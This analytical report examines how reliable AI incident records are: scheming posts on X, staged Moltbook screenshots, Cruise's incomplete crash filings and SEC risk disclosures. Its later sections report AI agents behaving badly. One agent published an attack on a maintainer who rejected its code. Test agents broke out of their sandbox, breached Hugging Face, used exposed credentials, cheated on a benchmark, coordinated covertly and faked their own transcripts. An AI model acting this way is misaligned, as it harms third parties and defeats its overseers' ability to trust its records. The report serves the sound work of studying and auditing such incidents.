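Many of the Toyota drivers were sure they had pressed the brake, and investigators could correct them partly because the cars carried data recorders. People who report AI incidents often have a record too, because chatbots and coding agents work in text. A saved conversation does not fade as the memories in the seizure experiment did, so a user can copy an answer exactly months later, even after forgetting it.

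A saved conversation can still mislead, because a user can forge, crop or misunderstand it. The largest study of such records found hundreds of credible-looking cases, but deciding which were credible took considerable judgement.

### From three million posts to 698 incidents

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted milder behaviour that might lead to scheming, whether or not it did any harm, so they use "incident" more loosely than most databases do.

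| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms, with an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model thought might be relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Distinct incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The abstract's description of the 183,420 posts as transcripts is too strong, because an image in a post could show anything and the researchers told the first model to keep borderline posts.

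The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A 4 means the behaviour is unusual and the post includes some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible. A 5 means the innocent explanation is less plausible than the alternative, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility in some doubt. A 7 means the post should concern a sceptical expert.

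Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8, which means nearly three quarters only just qualified. The score combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a 5 doesn't always mean weak evidence. A perfect transcript of a trivial lapse could get a 5, and so could a doubtful screenshot of an alarming one. The rubric requires credible evidence for a 6, and 182 incidents scored 6 or higher.

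### What the 52-post check tested

To check the scoring, two experts separately scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting for more. Nine models then scored the same posts, and the best, Opus 4.6, reached 0.77 agreement with the experts' combined score.

This doesn't show that the model reads posts better than a person. The average of two experts' scores varies less than either expert's own scores, so it is easier to agree with, and the researchers picked the best of nine models on the same posts they used to grade it. The check also used only 52 hand-picked posts, far too few to detect a low error rate that would still matter. Only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more, so if the model wrongly gave a 5 to just one post in 400, roughly 450 of the 895 would be mistakes.

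Even perfect agreement between the experts and the model would show only that they interpret a post the same way. They all looked at the same picture, so a good forgery would fool all of them.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues recognise this problem and list four ways a post can mislead:

- somebody may have doctored the screenshot;
- the user may lie about or exaggerate what happened, or leave out the context;
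- the system may have made an ordinary mistake that looks like scheming;
- the behaviour may come from an experiment and not from normal use.

Their main defence against all four is to instruct the scoring model to penalise jokes and promotions, assume an ordinary mistake when in doubt, and choose the lower of two scores. These instructions probably removed a lot of rubbish. But the model could judge only whether a screenshot looked plausible, so a careful forgery could still pass.

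The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and suggest contacting the person who posted if more certainty is needed. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report side effects of medicines. Nobody can vouch for every report, but the collection still helps identify things to investigate.

### Why incidents rose faster than posts

The study found a 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold. If incidents had grown only as fast as these posts, the last month would have had about 110, so an increase in posting can't explain the rise by itself. Chance is also very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

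Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show that AI systems became more likely to misbehave. Suppose five times as many people let coding agents work on their files, and each agent went wrong as often as before. Incidents would rise about fivefold, but general complaints about AI might rise much less, because people who don't use agents also complain about AI. Use of agents probably did grow quickly, since OpenClaw, free software for running an AI agent on one's own computer, came out in November, during the study.

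People may also have started posting better evidence. Because so many incidents score exactly 5, a small change in habits, such as sharing a whole exchange instead of one line, could lift many posts over the threshold. A separate growth figure for scores of 6 and above would help show whether the clearest cases rose as fast.

Publicity is another possibility. With the Toyota complaints, the regulator could identify old incidents because it knew when each one had happened. The form that the scoring model filled in has no field for the event's date, so the monthly totals seem to be grouped by the date of the post.

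The researchers counted some late reports. They listed five posts about Replit, an AI coding tool, as five incidents. By their own descriptions, one is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another is a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and a third is a round-up of failures by several tools. The deletion appears to be one the press covered in July, three months before the study period began.

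The merging worked much better in the case of an agent that deleted one user's emails, where it combined 112 posts into a single incident. Mistakes like the Replit one probably change the total only slightly, but they are still a reason to find out how much checking people did, because the appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review".

### Screenshots, share links and logs

Some chatbots let users create a share link, which other people can use to read a conversation on the AI company's own website. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that these links "cannot be doctored or faked". Forging a page at the company's genuine address would be hard, but a user could much more easily stage the conversation itself.

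ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to all their chats, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that people who open a shared link do not see them. A user could instruct ChatGPT to talk as though it feared deletion, ask it an innocent question and share the alarming answer, which would deceive readers even though ChatGPT wrote all of it.

A shared link can also omit the messages that led up to an answer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, sharing a whole chat includes everything up to that point, but sharing from an individual answer includes only that answer. The user can later update or delete the link, as OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains, so an editor who relies on one should save a copy immediately.

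Screenshots are easier to forge, because anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser before taking one. But they are often the only evidence, since many coding agents run in a command window rather than a chat that the user can share.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can miss or misrepresent |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Somebody posted this picture | The text may be false, and everything outside the frame is missing |
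| Share link | The company's system produced these answers | Custom instructions, earlier messages, other attempts at the same question |
| Developer's log | Everything that went into and came out of the system, with times | The company chooses which parts to release |
| Another website's log | What an account did on that site, and when | Who or what controlled the account |

A developer's log is the most complete of these, so investigators want it for finding causes. But people reading a complete log can still disagree about why something happened. When a coding agent deletes the wrong folder, the log may contain every command without showing whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them. The model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that such text does not always reflect the process that produced the answer.

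### Staged posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is an online forum that opened in January 2026 and officially lets only AI agents post. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion and denouncing humanity.

According to 9to5Mac, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots and said they were fake. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), Stewart found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

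Other posts did exist, but Moltbook's security was so poor that a person could post as any agent, so even a perfect screenshot proves only that the words appeared on the site. Even when an agent did write a post, a person may have suggested it. Fortune (2026) quotes Stewart's view that the site probably held a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics chosen by humans.

Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous posts from human-prompted ones. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so regular posts suggest an agent running by itself, while irregular ones suggest a person prompting it. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous account.

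Timing alone can't justify the label "human-influenced", since an agent might also post irregularly because its computer kept losing its connection. Li compared timing with two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of the posts and the profiles of the accounts' owners, and found no relationship with either. Li concludes that the signs measure different things, but timing could also be a poor guide to human involvement. The best evidence for using timing comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent. Irregular accounts made up 88% of those posting in the first six hours, which fits with their owners paying closer attention.

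News coverage could make the evidence sound firmer than it was. Business Today (2026) reported that MIT Technology Review had found that humans wrote the most dramatic posts. The magazine was more careful in the passage Schneier (2026) quotes in *On Moltbook*. It said "many people" had made the point that humans posing as bots posted a lot of the viral comments, and added that humans were also directing the real bots.

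### The matplotlib maintainer's report

Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes what happened after he rejected code from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A post on the agent's blog then accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and he quoted it at length.

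Readers could check Shambaugh's account without relying on his memory, because the proposed code, his refusal and the attack were all public. Willison (2026), another developer, cited the proposal by its number. With advice from a reader, Shambaugh then reconstructed the agent's activity from public data on GitHub, the site where the exchange took place. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh made the data available to download.

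These records show what the account did and when, but not who decided on the attack. Software evidently ran for 59 hours, and its owner could have sent it an instruction at any point.

At first, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to do it. The owner later came forward anonymously, denied directing the attack and shared the document that defined the agent's personality. Shambaugh then put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted on its own, 20% that the owner had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had been posing as an AI. He noted that he had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, and that the owner might have invented the whole account.

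The owner's denial is also hard to interpret. The owner denied ordering the attack, then wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", then denied reviewing the post. The owner probably left out a "not", but readers still have to guess what the sentence means even though they have its exact wording.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this incident their only 8, the highest score of any case they drew from more than three million posts. They cite the owner's document as evidence that nobody designed the agent to behave this way, and think malicious prompting was probably not the cause. This is a reasonable reading, but Shambaugh puts the chance that a person was behind the attack at one in four. The case still depends partly on whether to believe an anonymous witness.

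Secondhand accounts of the case also contained errors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later retracted the article. Shambaugh made a smaller error, citing the Tsinghua study as showing that humans posing as bots produced about 54% of Moltbook activity. Li had counted accounts, not activity, and had treated prompting a real agent as human influence. Both errors were easy to find because the original sources were available.

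### What a transcript leaves to the witness

With a transcript, no one has to remember the wording, and talking with another witness can't change it. But the user still chooses what to show. An answer that a chatbot gives once in 50 attempts on average looks the same in a screenshot as one it gives every time, and a user who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

The user usually writes a caption too. Like the verb "smashed" in Loftus and Palmer's experiment, a caption saying that a chatbot "lied" could affect how people interpret an ambiguous answer. The scoring model also read the captions, although it was instructed to score the behaviour and ignore the user's alarm. The researchers could test how well that instruction worked by having the model rescore the screenshots without the captions.

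Leading questions may be a problem for AI systems as well as for witnesses. In several of the study's examples, the system "admitted" to deception or a hidden motive after the user confronted it. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users may confess to something it did not do. Its confession is a new answer to an accusing question, not a record of why it gave the earlier answer. The system's behavior before the accusation is better evidence, much as a witness's first account is usually better than one given after several interviews.

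People can also change their minds about an old transcript. A user who has since read about scheming may reread a conversation and see deception in what had looked like a bug. Background reading had a similar effect on blame in the forklift experiment. Other people can at least reread the transcript and disagree with the new interpretation.

We still depend on ordinary memory for anything that happened off the screen. If a user reports that an agent deleted a folder of family photographs, the log may preserve the exact command and the time it ran, but perhaps only the user knows whether the folder contained any photographs.

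## Does being answerable make a record more accurate?

A company can have complete logs of an incident and still leave the worst part out of its filing. People who trust accountable records expect the duty to report, and the penalties behind it, to discourage this. A penalty could affect three qualities of a record:

- truth, meaning whether what it states is correct;
- completeness, meaning whether it leaves out anything important;
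- frankness about causes, meaning whether the company admits what it thinks went wrong.

A record can be accurate without being complete or explaining why something happened. "The car braked and stopped" is true even if the car then drove off, and a description that includes both movements may still not explain why it drove off.

### When people expect to justify themselves

Psychologists define accountability as pressure to justify one's views to other people. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this pressure reduces errors of judgement, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know what their audience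 believes. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular answer.

Tetlock and two colleagues tested part of this in an experiment published in 1989 as *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*. People who knew their audience's views, and had not yet committed themselves, shifted towards those views. People who did not know their audience's views thought more flexibly and looked for weaknesses in their own position. People who had already committed themselves spent most of their effort defending what they had said.

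The psychologist interviewed in Government Executive (2017) described the same defensiveness in people who must answer for something they cannot undo. They look for reasons they were right and their critics were wrong, and they become more rigid.

A regulator meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions because it has a legitimate reason to ask about an AI incident and should want accuracy. But by the time a company reports an incident, it has already released the system and may have told the public it was safe, so its staff have a position to defend. A routine log avoids this problem because its entries are made before anyone knows there will be something to explain.

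Much of this research concerns opinions and decisions rather than memory, and thinking harder cannot help people recall something they never noticed. Laboratory participants also don't face penalties anywhere near a million-dollar fine. *Do the Right Thing* came somewhat closer to real working conditions by simulating a meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead the staff to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to.

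According to a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts, accountability can change how analysts think or only what they say they think. The employee who drafts an incident filing answers to a regulator, but also to managers and company lawyers, whose views are probably much easier to guess than the regulator's.

### Police officers as witnesses

Police officers write reports as part of their job and can get into trouble for false ones. If a duty to report improved memory, officers' accounts should match video better than those of civilians in the same position. The studies below are small and do not make that comparison.

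When Adams, Paterson and MacDougall published *Law and (rec)order* in 2020, they knew of only one study of how body-camera footage affected officers' reports. In that study, eleven officers completed a training exercise on the use of force and wrote statements about it. They then watched footage from cameras on their eyewear and corrected their statements, which removed some of the errors but not all. The study shows that trained officers make mistakes in written statements, but eleven people are far too few to establish how often.

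Adams and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 97 students instead of officers. The students wore chest cameras while they watched a two-minute theft in virtual reality. A week later, half of them wrote a statement and half did not. Half of each group then watched their own footage while the others watched an unrelated video. Finally, everyone wrote a statement or revised their earlier one.

Watching the footage made the statements more complete and more accurate. But students who revised an earlier statement after watching the footage also deleted true details that their camera had not recorded. The camera covered a much narrower view than the headset, so it missed some of what the students saw. With only about 24 students in each of the four combinations, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

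An engineer who reads the logs before writing anything might make the same mistake by leaving out a warning light or a phone call because it isn't in the logs. Most of the fifty large American police departments that Adams and colleagues cite let officers watch their footage without restriction, even when an officer's own conduct is in question. The experiment is another reason to save an officer's first account, given before they watch any footage.

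The 2024 comparison also provides little evidence about whether duty improves memory. In *A comparison of recall methods for high-stress critical incidents in police training*, Roscoe, Gough and colleagues (2024) tested 42 Australian officers, but they calculated that they needed 52 for an 80% chance of detecting even a large difference between two groups.

Half the officers entered a room where actors threatened them with a shotgun and reached for a pistol. The other half found the actors holding a magazine and some envelopes. Immediately afterwards, one officer from each pair wrote a statement on a blank sheet of paper, and the other gave a free account and then answered 20 questions. The researchers checked both officers' accounts against video.

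Interviews and written statements produced similar numbers of correct details overall. But after the threatening scene, interviewed officers recalled a median of 6 details about the surroundings, and officers who wrote statements recalled 3. Each group in that comparison had only about ten officers, and 20 questions prompt details that a blank page does not. The difference is still a reason to doubt that the "short and plain statement" in the state AI laws will capture much about the circumstances of an incident. No civilians took part, and the officers faced no penalty for their answers, so the study cannot show whether their training or their duty made them better witnesses.

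Schade and Thielgen, who work at a German police university, argue that readers should not treat police reports as objective records. Their 2022 article, *Problems With Police Reports as Data Sources*, is a commentary on another team's difficulties with American police reports and contains no new data. They point out that officers often write reports at the end of a shift, from notes and memory, and may decide not to write one at all. They also expect officers who may have acted illegally to avoid incriminating themselves. But they think officers may describe a crime scene better than civilians do, because officers have seen so many.

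If they are right, experience could make an officer's report of someone else's accident more accurate than a bystander's, but self-interest could make an officer's report of their own shooting less accurate. An AI company reporting on its own product is more like the officer reporting their own shooting, because it also has an interest in how the incident is described.

### A railroad's account of its own accident

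In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, American courts had to decide how far to trust a company's account of its own accident. On Christmas Day 1940, a train hit a car at a crossing in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts. The crash severely injured the driver, Hoffman, and killed his wife. Hoffman sued, saying that the crew had not rung a bell or blown a whistle and that the train had no proper headlight.

Two days after the crash, the train's engineer gave a signed statement to a railroad manager, with a representative of the state utilities commission present. The engineer died before the trial, so the railroad offered the statement as a business record. The trial judge refused to admit it, and the jury awarded Hoffman about $34,000.

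The appeals court upheld the judge's ruling by two votes to one. In *Hoffman v. Palmer*, Judge Frank (1942) returned to Wigmore's reasons for trusting routine entries. Wigmore thought the strongest was that employees fear censure from their superiors for mistakes. Frank observed that this fear encourages accuracy only if the superior wants the truth. An engineer who described the accident too favourably to the railroad had little reason to fear its censure, and Frank wrote that the statement was loaded "with motives to misrepresent the facts".

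Frank compared it to the reports that ships' crews wrote after a disaster. The crews had a duty to make these reports, but courts would not accept them as evidence in the ship's favour. An earlier judge had remarked that crews nearly always described the waves as "mountain high".

In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the statement was inadmissible, but for a different reason. The Court reasoned that a railroad needs its payrolls and bills to operate, whereas the "primary utility" of accident statements "is in litigating, not in railroading." If regular record-keeping were enough, any company could get its own version of every accident into evidence by always writing one.

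Neither court found that the engineer had lied, and the crew may well have rung the bell. The rulings took away one reason to trust the statement, but they were not evidence that it was false.

A filing under the AI laws differs from the engineer's statement because a statute requires it and a regulator reads it. But Frank's argument about censure still applies. If nobody outside the company could find out that the filing made the incident sound less serious than it was, the people at the company may not get into trouble for it.

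### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

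Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within one day and again on the tenth day. The form required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise also dealt with two California agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services. The table combines the accounts in NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) and other government documents.

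| Date in 2023 | What Cruise provided | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Spoken summary and video on a call with NHTSA | No; that part of the video failed to play |
| 3 October | Copy of the full video, sent to NHTSA | Yes |
| 3 October | One-day written report to NHTSA | No |
| 3 October | Video shown at a meeting with the DMV and highway patrol | Disputed |
| 3 October | Phone call to the utilities commission | No |
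| 11 October | Ten-day written report to NHTSA | No |
| 13 October | Full video, sent to the DMV at its request | Yes |
| 19 October | Full video, sent to the utilities commission after a formal request | Yes |
| 3 November | Updated written report to NHTSA | Yes |

The DMV says that the footage it saw at a meeting on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. According to The Robot Report, Cruise said it had shown the DMV the complete video several times at that meeting.

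The dragging came to light because Cruise's reports were not the only record. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, and a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA. The DMV then told the utilities commission that a longer video existed.

News coverage played a smaller part in the government documents. In her sworn *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023), an analyst at the utilities commission, says she already knew about the crash from news articles when Cruise phoned her. Cruise told her that the taxi had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance.

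On 24 October, the day the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, the company said in a blog post that the taxi had pulled the woman forward about 20 feet. Its written reports to NHTSA did not mention this for another ten days, so its informal account was initially more complete than its official one. The post was less reliable about Cruise's own conduct. In it, Cruise said it had "proactively" shared the full video with regulators, including the utilities commission. Kong called this inaccurate, and her colleague Dilgassa (2023) swore that Cruise had sent the video only in response to a data request.

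The consequences took more than a year to arrive.

| Date | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of Cruise's driverless service |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

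The commission fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can take Cruise to court if it breaks the terms.

Cruise also admitted to the criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, confirms that NHTSA received the full video on the day of the first report. By NHTSA's account, the video came first, so whatever Cruise's employees intended, they filed a misleading report with an agency that already had the evidence to correct it.

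The threat of penalties therefore did not prevent the omission. It may have improved other records, because Cruise reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. But Cruise is only one company, and it got caught, so its case can't show how many companies file complete reports because they fear a fine, or how many leave out details without being noticed.

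### Which parts of a record a penalty can reach

NHTSA faulted Cruise's two reports for being incomplete, not for containing false statements. Someone who checked each sentence against the video might have found no mistake and still would not have known that the taxi had dragged anyone.

Penalties should improve accuracy most for plain facts, such as the time of a crash or whether a car stopped. An outsider may be able to check these facts, and a company that knows this has good reason to get them right. This is probably why an official filing deserves more trust than a news story on such details.

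Punishing an omission is harder because a regulator first has to know what is missing. The California Public Utilities Commission at least doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. Its 2023 order to Cruise, *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling*, explains that a company can break the rule against misleading the commission merely by leaving out essential facts. But the agencies needed the video to discover what Cruise had left out. A state office that receives a paragraph about an AI model deceiving its developer will usually have no comparable evidence unless it asks for the logs.

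Penalties probably do the least to make companies frank about causes. Video showed that the taxi moved, but not why. Explaining why required knowledge of Cruise's software, and a company that gives a wrong explanation can often truthfully call it an honest mistake. NHTSA tried to deal with this by requiring Cruise to submit a plan for describing its driving system's role in a crash. Such a plan can make a company address the subject, but it cannot ensure that the regulator hears what the engineers really think.

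### What companies avoid writing down

Cruise had to report its crash, but companies have no such duty for most AI incidents and can decide for themselves whether to write anything down. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that the law gives them a reason not to. People who sue over a defective product have to prove that it harmed them. Through a process called discovery, they can demand the company's list of incidents, which records harms and perhaps its engineers' views on what caused them. The companies that best understand their failures therefore have the strongest reason not to describe them.

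McGregor expects new lawsuits to make this worse. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly two thousand similar cases were pending its outcome.

McGregor relies mostly on experience. After eight years, companies have not joined the shared system of incident data that the database was supposed to start. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason, but companies could also stay out because sharing takes staff time or embarrasses them. McGregor acknowledges that many companies keep user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labeled "incidents". So the law may be affecting what companies call their records as well as whether they keep them.

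McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer but leave outsiders less to learn from. For example, someone who reads a requirement to check for a person under the car before moving can't tell from it whether a car ever dragged anyone.

Penalties for false or missing filings, by contrast, encourage companies to file accurate reports. Under the law behind the federal crash order, each day without a proper report is a separate violation, so the potential penalty grows with each day of delay. A duty to file also gives companies a reason to keep notes, because without them it is hard to write an accurate report within a few days.

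Which pressure is stronger depends partly on how much money is at stake. Suppose an honest note about the cause of an injury would raise a company's chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit by five percentage points. The note's expected cost would be $5 million. In New York and Illinois, the largest fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, and it applies only to incidents the law covers. A company that cared only about money would risk the fine rather than write the note. It might decide differently if it could lose its licence to operate, as Cruise did for a time, or if its managers feared prosecution.

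However, the two pressures mostly affect different documents. A company could file every report the law requires, truthfully and on time, while its lawyers discouraged engineers from writing down their theories about what went wrong. The filings would then be good evidence that incidents happened but poor evidence of what caused them.

In 1910 Congress dealt with a similar conflict on the railroads, in a law that the Supreme Court cited in *Palmer v. Hoffman*. The law required railroads to report accidents and their causes every month, under oath, but barred anyone from using those reports in a lawsuit for damages. Railroads were still under pressure to tell the truth and had one less reason to hide it. But under such a rule, injured people lose a piece of evidence and have to prove the same facts some other way. The new state AI laws exempt filings from public-records requests, but that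 alone would not stop an injured person's lawyer from asking the company for its own copy.

McGregor wants AI to have blameless reporting like aviation's, in which people expect an honest report to prevent the next accident rather than get them punished. Regulators could still fine a company like Cruise under such a system, as long as the fine was for hiding the dragging and not for the crash. In practice the two are hard to separate. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit both because it judged the vehicles unsafe and because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

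An employee could also tell outsiders what a company has left out of its filing. Suppose an engineer describes a failure to an outside evaluator, and the company then fires the engineer. The company says the engineer broke its confidentiality rules, and the engineer says the company fired them for speaking about safety. An outsider could not judge between them without seeing the messages and the rules.

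The engineer's colleagues would have to decide what to tell the evaluator before anyone settled the dispute. The company would pay any fine for a false filing, but an employee who speaks too freely, or is merely thought to have, may lose their job.

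## What does each kind of record leave out?

Cruise filed reports that left out the worst part of its crash, but most AI incidents produce no filing. Anyone who wants to know how many incidents happened, or whether to believe a rumour that no official record supports, needs to know the extent of under-reporting in each kind of record, meaning the share of real incidents that never enter it. That share can be very high even if every entry is correct.

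### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares on US markets must describe their significant risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets' regulator. These records are accountable because companies can face legal liability if the filings mislead, and unlike most of the other records, they are open to everyone.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 18,229 filings by 328 companies with 9,001 AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files with the SEC. For 1,901 of those, the company filed both before and after the incident.

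Companies cannot name an incident in a warning written before it happens, so the researchers matched incidents to warnings by type of risk. They had AI models sort both into the same 24 types and checked samples by hand. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company named its type of risk in its next filing or reported the incident directly. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned about that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet named no matching risk in its filings before or afterwards.

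| Kind of harm | Matched incidents | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 67% |
| Harms to society at large, such as disinformation | 169 | 2% |
| All kinds | 1,901 | 50% |

For exactly half of the incidents, the company did not name the type of risk either beforehand or afterward. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

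Companies warned in advance about 1% of harms to society, and naming few risks does not fully explain that low figure. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types a thousand times among each company's incidents from the same year, and found that companies would have warned about 29% of these harms by chance.

The 50% figure makes the companies' disclosure look better than it is, because a match requires only a warning of the right type. Nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. When a company had warned of a risk both before and after an incident, it left the passage unchanged 45% of the time. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already come true.

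Such warnings have also spread quickly. The share of incidents in which companies failed to name the type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Some of the added warnings may be boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on cybersecurity, which found that warnings became a poorer guide to later breaches after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include them regardless of their exposure.

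The study's main limit is that these filings exist to inform investors. A company has to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and lost traffic at Turkish newspapers may cost Alphabet nothing. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because the cost of a single AI failure is tiny compared with its revenue. The researchers therefore don't treat a missing warning as a breach of the law. A safety regulator that asked companies about harm to the public might get much fuller answers.

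All 9,001 incidents came from databases that rely mostly on the news, so the study can show which incidents the filings left out but not which ones journalists missed. The comparison also excludes companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents in the data than any filing company except Alphabet.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It had also put the agents in an environment without open internet access, but some of them found a way out.

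Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

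Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack, including one it had not released. It said the models were trying to cheat on the test by taking the solutions from Hugging Face's database. The announcement did not give the number of agents or mention that they had cooperated. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services, and "a few accounts" during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack, which does not rule out smaller incidents.

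California's reporting law did not produce a filing that could fill the gaps. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

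Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had already explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the attack might not qualify. They pointed out that three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The law does cover autonomous cyberattacks, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* shows, but only those that could do catastrophic harm. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developer, and Arnold and Llerena could not tell from the public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They complained that the law makes reporting depend on facts that often only a report would reveal.

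METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published some of those facts on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

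METR also found that agents had worked on ways to fake their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked passages, though all the faking it saw was small in scale. Investigators can therefore no longer assume that a developer's logs are free of tampering by the system under investigation.

Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published, so the faked transcripts might also have changed the legal question. But the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this is not the same as subverting OpenAI's monitoring. The law would also require evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

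The investigation also had large gaps. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local notes that the company had detected irregular activity in May. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the report says so. METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

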